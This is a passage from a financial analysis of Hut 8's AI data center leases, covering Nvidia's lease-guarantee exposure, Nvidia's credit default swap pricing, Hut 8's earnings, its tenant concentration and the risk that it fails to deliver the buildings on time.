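If phase two also lost its user after six years, Nvidia would owe twice as much. The table shows Nvidia's loss if another company takes the space at half of Nvidia's rent.

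| | One phase | Both phases |
|---|---|---|
| Rent Nvidia still owes | $6.4 billion | $12.8 billion |
| Loss if it relets at half the rent immediately | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Loss if it relets at half the rent after one empty year | $3.5 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Loss if nobody takes the space | $6.4 billion | $12.8 billion |

Under the triple-net terms, Nvidia would also pay the upkeep of an empty building.

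The half-rent assumption is harsh but not absurd. In year 7, Nvidia would be paying about $149 per kilowatt per month. Half of that is about $75, which is 40% below the lease's starting price. Rents would have to fall that far after years in which companies competed for every available megawatt. But the user is most likely to leave when computing is cheap and space is plentiful, so Nvidia could not count on high rents.

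Nvidia could also make money on the lease. If market rents grew by 5% a year from today's level, they would reach about $168 by year 7, and a new occupant might pay Nvidia about $77 million a year more per phase than Nvidia owed Hut 8.

Nvidia may hold some security against the loss, though neither it nor Lambda has disclosed any for Beacon Point. The AI clouds whose leases Nvidia already guarantees have put $712 million in escrow, about a fifth of the maximum it could owe under those guarantees. An escrow equal to a fifth of the base rent on one Beacon Point phase would be nearly $2 billion, enough to cover about 60% of the loss from reletting at half price.

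The loss also looks modest next to the profit on the chips. Nvidia would earn a gross profit of roughly $9 billion to $12 billion on the first set of equipment in phase one, so it would still make money overall even if the building then stood empty for nine years.

But with chips in short supply, Nvidia could probably have sold that first set elsewhere. In that case, the $3.2 billion would be a loss, with no extra profit from the first set to offset it.

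### The price of insuring Nvidia's debt

Investors can insure against a borrower's default with a *credit default swap*. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower fails to pay. The fee rises when investors get more worried or when more of them want protection.

On July 27, the yearly fee to insure Nvidia's debt for five years through credit default swaps rose by about 0.14 percentage points during the day, to about 0.82%. At that rate, insuring $10 million of debt cost about $82,000 a year, according to 龙 in *英伟达CDS创纪录飙升，甲骨文遭降级*. The rise was the largest within one day since active trading in these swaps began in November 2025.

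A set of very large deals caused the jump, and Beacon Point was not among them. Nvidia had announced a partnership worth more than $500 billion with the parent of SK Hynix, a Korean memory maker. It was also reportedly discussing a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI's campus in Ohio and $350 billion of financing for OpenAI's chips. The proposed guarantee alone was about 70 times the total that *Nvidia weighs $250 billion guarantee* (James, 2026) gives for Nvidia's earlier lease guarantees. The Financial Times named Nvidia as Hut 8's tenant a day after the jump, so that news cannot have contributed.

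Nvidia's shares fell 5% the same day, and Apple overtook it as the most valuable company. The cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and others had also reached new highs in the preceding days.

If a default would cost bondholders 60% of their money, a common assumption, Nvidia's fee of 0.82% implies a chance of default of about 1.4% a year. The actual chance is probably lower, because sellers of protection want a profit for taking the risk. Oracle's fee was 2.15%, while Alphabet's was 0.67%. Nvidia's fee was slightly higher than Alphabet's even though their credit is comparable, which looks like unease about Nvidia's new commitments rather than doubt about its ability to pay.

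Nvidia cut the planned guarantee by more than half in August (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*), but demand for protection against a default on its debt continued. By late September, the cost of insuring that debt had doubled since the start of the year, and investors had traded protection on $6.9 billion of it in six months, according to *英伟达成美国信用违约互换最活跃标的之一 对冲需求飙升* (东方财富网, 2026). The article links the increase to Nvidia's heavy borrowing as well as its AI deals. Nvidia had sold $25 billion of notes in June, so some buyers of protection were probably just hedging new bonds.

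Reuters' *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (2026) reported that the cost of insuring US technology companies' debt reached another record in October, with particular stress around data centers that depend on future revenue. The sector's costs have therefore risen since July. It is unclear whether the fee for insuring Nvidia's own debt is above 0.82% in December, after two months that included Huang's departure and another quarter of record revenue.

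### The $500 billion plan

Nvidia's August plan to raise more than $500 billion of outside money relies on preliminary agreements with investment firms including Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The firms would set up financing platforms, decide for themselves which projects are good enough to fund, and provide the money to Nvidia's customers and partners.

The full $500 billion could pay for roughly 8 to 11 gigawatts of IT capacity, or 12 to 15 campuses the size of Beacon Point. This estimate uses Nvidia's own figures for Ohio and what Hut 8 borrowed to build phase one, which together imply a cost of about $47 billion to $59 billion per gigawatt, including the building and Nvidia's equipment. But the $500 billion is a target "over time" and is not available to draw on today. The agreements are memorandums of understanding, and Nvidia warns that they may not lead to final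 contracts.

If the plan works as described, it would shift much of the credit risk from Nvidia to the platform's investors, who would take the loss when a neocloud failed to repay a loan. Those investors would probably include insurers and pension funds, so the risk would spread to people with no stake in chip sales. An outside lender would also have a reason to refuse weak projects, whereas Nvidia may be tempted to approve them to sell chips.

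Nvidia may take back some of the risk by choosing to provide "limited residual-value support" for part of certain projects. In a hypothetical case, a platform finances $10 billion of equipment, and Nvidia promises that it will be worth at least $3 billion after five years. If the equipment is then worth only $1 billion, Nvidia pays $2 billion. Old chips would lose value fastest if demand fell or if Nvidia's newer chips made them obsolete, so the payments could again come due in a bad year.

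How often lenders ask for this support would be a good test of the circular-financing argument. If lenders require it for most projects, Nvidia's credit is still supporting its sales, though through an investment firm. Independent investors believe in the demand enough to risk their own money if they finance neoclouds without it.

At Beacon Point, the plan could help Lambda pay for its chips, but Nvidia would still owe Hut 8 the rent. That obligation would end only if a financing platform or another company took over the leases and had strong enough credit for Hut 8 to release Nvidia.

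## What the leases change for Hut 8

Hut 8 still earns almost all its revenue from computing, mainly bitcoin mining. Its total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $71 million. Once both Beacon Point buildings are open, their rent should start at about $264 million a quarter. But neither of Hut 8's first two AI campuses will bring in rent before the second quarter of 2027, and much of that rent will go to lenders.

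### What Hut 8 earns now

Hut 8 had revenue of $74.9 million in the second quarter. Its Compute segment, which combines mining with some cloud services, brought in $72.5 million. Digital Infrastructure, the segment where the AI rent should appear, brought in $1.3 million. Hut 8 is not yet recording rent from the leases in Insider Monkey's *Hut 8 (HUT) Has $26.6B in Leases, but Where Is the Revenue?* because a landlord starts recording rent when the tenant gets the space, and the buildings are unfinished.

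Bitcoin's price affects Hut 8's results through the value of the coins that American Bitcoin mines and the value of the coins that both companies hold. Hut 8 has to record changes in the value of those holdings as gains or losses even if it sells nothing. In the second quarter of 2026, these losses came to $138.6 million, out of a net loss of $177.1 million. A year earlier, a gain of $217.6 million had produced a net profit of $137.5 million. Without these gains and losses, Hut 8 would have made an operating loss in both quarters, of about $68 million in 2026 and $30 million in 2025.

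The third quarter looked much better. Hut 8 earned $0.98 a share when analysts had expected a loss of $0.72, although revenue was below forecasts, according to Griffin's *Hut 8 (NASDAQ:HUT) Posts Quarterly Earnings Results* (2026). Using the previous quarter's share count, that is a profit of about $116 million. American Bitcoin made a profit of $126 million in the same quarter, according to Basis Desk's *American Bitcoin Posts $126M Q3 Profit, Holds 8,427 BTC* (2026). Hut 8 owns a majority of American Bitcoin, so at least $63 million of that profit belongs to Hut 8's shareholders.

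The profit therefore probably came much more from bitcoin than from AI. American Bitcoin's cash and bitcoin were worth a total of $497 million at the end of June, so its roughly 8,000 coins cannot have been worth more than about $62,000 each. The price was about $80,000 on November 4, when the company reported its results. By November 30 it had fallen below $59,000, about half its price at the end of September 2025, when Hut 8 (2025) valued 13,696 bitcoin at $1.6 billion. If bitcoin ends December below its end-September price, Hut 8 will probably report another large loss.

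Genoot told investors in August that future bitcoin exposure would be mainly at American Bitcoin, according to The Block. That won't make Hut 8's reported results less volatile as long as they include American Bitcoin's results.

### When the AI rent arrives

Analysts expect Hut 8's digital infrastructure revenue to grow from $5 million in 2026 to $239 million in 2027 and $1.2 billion in 2028, according to *Hut 8 revenue set for sharp AI infrastructure inflection* (Verma and Mohanty, 2026), an article from S&P Global's research arm. The segment would provide more than 80% of Hut 8's revenue in 2028.

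For comparison with these forecasts, the lease estimates below assume that full rent begins at River Bend and at each phase of Beacon Point in the middle of the quarter in which its first hall is due.

| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' forecast | $239 million | $1.2 billion |
| Rent collected, if on schedule | $433 million | $1.25 billion |
| Revenue reported, with rent spread evenly | $538 million | $1.53 billion |

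The last row is higher because American accounting rules normally require landlords to spread fixed rent increases evenly over the lease. In phase one's first full year, Hut 8 would report about $655 million of revenue but collect only $527 million.

Both estimates are too high for 2027, since the halls will open one by one. Even so, the analysts seem to have allowed for a slow start or a delay of a few months. It is unclear whether their 2028 figure counts rent as Hut 8 collects it or follows the accounting rules. In the first case, they expect almost everything to be open on time. In the second, they have left out about a fifth of the revenue. The forecasts also predate the December 1 lease, which could add about $190 million of rent in 2027 if Hut 8 finishes that building on time.

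### From net operating income to profit

Hut 8 advertises more than $1.3 billion of average yearly net operating income (NOI) from Beacon Point, but much less will reach shareholders. The example below covers phase one's first full year, with rent spread evenly. It assumes that the building costs $4 billion and lasts 25 years on average, and that profits are taxed at 21%.

| Phase one, first full year | Amount |
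|---|---|
| Net operating income | $655 million |
| Interest | −$260 million |
| Depreciation | −$160 million |
| Share of head-office costs | −$113 million |
| Profit before tax | $122 million |
| Profit after tax | $96 million |

So about 15% of the NOI becomes profit. The head-office figure is the least certain. Hut 8's general and administrative expenses were $76 million in the second quarter, up from $30 million a year earlier. The example assigns phase one 37% of those expenses at an annual rate, equal to its share of the AI capacity leased by July. The profit could disappear if these expenses keep growing this fast. If they level off, the profit should grow each year as Beacon Point DC repays its notes and the interest falls.

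Interest is much harder to cover until the buildings open. Interest on the notes for River Bend and phase one totals about $115 million a quarter, more than Hut 8's entire revenue. The company can pay it only because it borrowed money to cover interest during construction.

New shares also reduce what each shareholder gets. Hut 8 averaged 118.5 million shares in the second quarter, 14% more than a year earlier, so an investor who owned 1% of the company and bought no more would have ended up with 0.88%. The investment firm Coatue also converted a $150 million note into shares, which cleared the parent company's general debt but reduced existing holders' stakes. In the example, phase one earns about $0.81 a share. Another 14% increase in the share count would cut that to $0.71, even with the same NOI.

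### The December lease

Hut 8 will also build an AI data center in-house for the first time under its $7.2 billion lease with an unnamed AI developer (Hut 8, 2026). The lease should generate an average of $400 million in net operating income a year over 18 years, and two 10-year renewal options could raise its value to $21.3 billion.

The site appears to be a working bitcoin mine. According to secwatch.observer, Hut 8's subsidiaries gave notice to remove about 200 MW of American Bitcoin's machines, the same amount of power the new tenant will use. They also changed their hosting agreement with American Bitcoin to include payments of $25 million up front, $25 million for removal and up to $410.7 million over 36 months, which look like compensation to American Bitcoin for giving up the power.

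If so, clearing the site could cost Hut 8 up to $461 million, almost half of the first three years' rent under the new lease. More than half of that money would go indirectly to Hut 8's shareholders through the company's stake in American Bitcoin, and the rest to American Bitcoin's other investors.

### Dependence on one tenant

In July, Beacon Point made up $19.6 billion of Hut 8's $26.6 billion in base-term contract value, or 74%. The December lease raised the total to $35.4 billion and reduced Beacon Point's share to about 55%. Beacon Point's share of expected yearly net operating income is higher, at about 60%, because the December lease spreads its value over more years.

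The new total is about $1.6 billion more than the sum of $26.6 billion and $7.2 billion. EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026) reports this gap, and also reports that Hut 8's utility capacity rose from 1,330 to 1,530 MW, which matches the 200 MW build-out. The extra value therefore doesn't seem to come from another site.

Hut 8's AI leases are now worth up to $89.1 billion if tenants use every renewal option, or $67.8 billion without the December lease. Beacon Point accounts for $50.2 billion, and River Bend would add about $17.9 billion if its renewals work the same way, for a total of $68.1 billion. The maximum from the older leases therefore does not appear to have grown. If the committed rent rose anyway, a tenant may have committed to part of a renewal period early.

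One extra year on both Beacon Point leases would add about $1.64 billion, which is close to the extra rent. Two extra years on one of them, or nearly three at River Bend, would come about as close. Hut 8 has not announced any such change, so this is only a guess. If the extra rent comes from Beacon Point, the tenant accounts for about 60% of contract value rather than 55%.

Depending on one tenant is less risky when that tenant is as financially strong as Nvidia. Investment-grade companies hold or guarantee all of Hut 8's earlier AI leases, but coverage of the December lease mentions no guarantor. Hut 8 may have reduced its dependence on one company by accepting a financially weaker tenant. If the new tenant is Anthropic, it would be using both sites, though Nvidia would still owe the rent at Beacon Point.

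The more realistic risk is that Hut 8 could have 704 MW to fill at around the same time, because the two base terms end about a year apart. Expanding River Bend would spread that risk, and Hut 8 is considering adding another 1,000 MW there. Fluidstack has a right of first offer on the expansion, but the site does not yet have the power for it.

### How the shares moved

| Date in 2026 | News | Share price |
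|---|---|---|
| May 6 | First Beacon Point lease | Up nearly 30% |
| July 20 | Second Beacon Point lease | Up about 5% in early trading |
| August 4 | Second-quarter results, a day after the Texas audit order | Down as much as 8% |
| November 6 | Two days after third-quarter results | Opened up 10% |
| November 11 | Analysts' cuts | Up 9% |
| November 13 | A day after Huang's resignation | Down 9.5% during trading |
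| December 1 | The $7.2 billion lease | Up more than 12% in early trading |

The two Beacon Point leases were worth the same, but Hut 8's shares moved far less after the second. Investors had probably expected it, since the tenant already had a right of first offer on the rest of the campus. By then the shares had also nearly doubled since January, according to CFi.CN's *Hut 8签98亿AI数据中心15年大单 股价早盘涨5%* (2026), so some of the second lease's value may already have been in the price.

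The December lease raised Hut 8's share price more than the second Beacon Point lease had, although the December lease is worth about a quarter less. Faisal and CoinLab's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2B AI data center lease* (2026) both report the rise. A new customer and a building due within months may have impressed investors more than a second phase due in 2028.

However, one-day moves in Hut 8's shares are weak evidence of what a lease is worth. The shares closed at $45.95 on November 5 (Jones, 2026, *Hut 8 (NASDAQ:HUT) Shares Gap Up*). They rose 9% on November 11 even as analysts were cutting their price targets (Moadel, 2026, *Hut 8 Jumps 9%, MARA Rallies 8% Despite Analyst Cuts*), and closed at $61.97 the next day. Then they fell again (Ryder, 2026, *Hut 8 (NASDAQ:HUT) Stock Price Down 9.5%*). The week's 35% rise came without a new AI lease announcement from Hut 8, yet it added about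 $1.9 billion to the company's market value, slightly more than the total that phase one's committed rent should leave Hut 8 after its debt.

### Whether Hut 8 can deliver

Hut 8 has not yet handed over an AI building of this size. In August, Genoot pointed to the company's record of connecting large sites, called delivery "our central priority" and said Hut 8 was expanding its team.

River Bend provides the best evidence so far. According to Hut 8's own reports, by August it had started putting up the building, was still working on the substation and had received the first equipment with long delivery times. That is progress, but the harder work of installing and commissioning the power and cooling systems was still ahead.

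River Bend is also behind Hut 8's earlier schedule. In November 2025, Genoot still expected it to be operating in late 2026, but the first hall is now due in the second quarter of 2027. Hut 8 had no tenant when he gave the earlier date and signed the lease a month later, so the delay probably came more from the search for a tenant than from construction problems. Still, it shows that Hut 8's dates for unleased sites deserve little weight.

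An older dispute also concerns what Hut 8 told investors about its sites. Shareholders sued, alleging that executives had made misleading statements in connection with the company's 2023 merger about the infrastructure at King Mountain, a site it partly owns. Hut 8 settled the lawsuits on November 30 and agreed to governance reforms and $500,000 in legal fees, according to Basis Desk's *Hut 8 Settles Merger Derivative Lawsuits* (2026). Such a small settlement is weak evidence of whether the claims were true, and weaker evidence of whether Hut 8 can build a data center.

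Another bitcoin miner has already made a similar change. Core Scientific was billing customers for 485 MW in the third quarter and earned $215.4 million from renting out data center space, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). That is three times Hut 8's total revenue. A company with a mining background can therefore build at this scale, but Core Scientific's success is not evidence about whether Hut 8's engineers and contractors can.

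The December lease makes Hut 8's task harder. The company has promised to finish that building in the second quarter of 2027, four to seven months after signing. At River Bend, the gap between the lease and the first hall is at least 15 months. The building already has power, which saves a lot of time, but Hut 8 still has to remove the mining machines and build for AI. It will do this work itself while it hands over River Bend's first hall and prepares Beacon Point's first hall for the following quarter.

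The doubt about delivery therefore seems justified, but a delay of several months is much more likely than a failure to finish. Jacobs and Vertiv bring experience that Hut 8 lacks, and Hut 8 has already raised the construction money for phase one. River Bend's first hall will be the best test before Beacon Point opens. If that hall is late, Hut 8 will have only a few months to fix the same problems in Texas.
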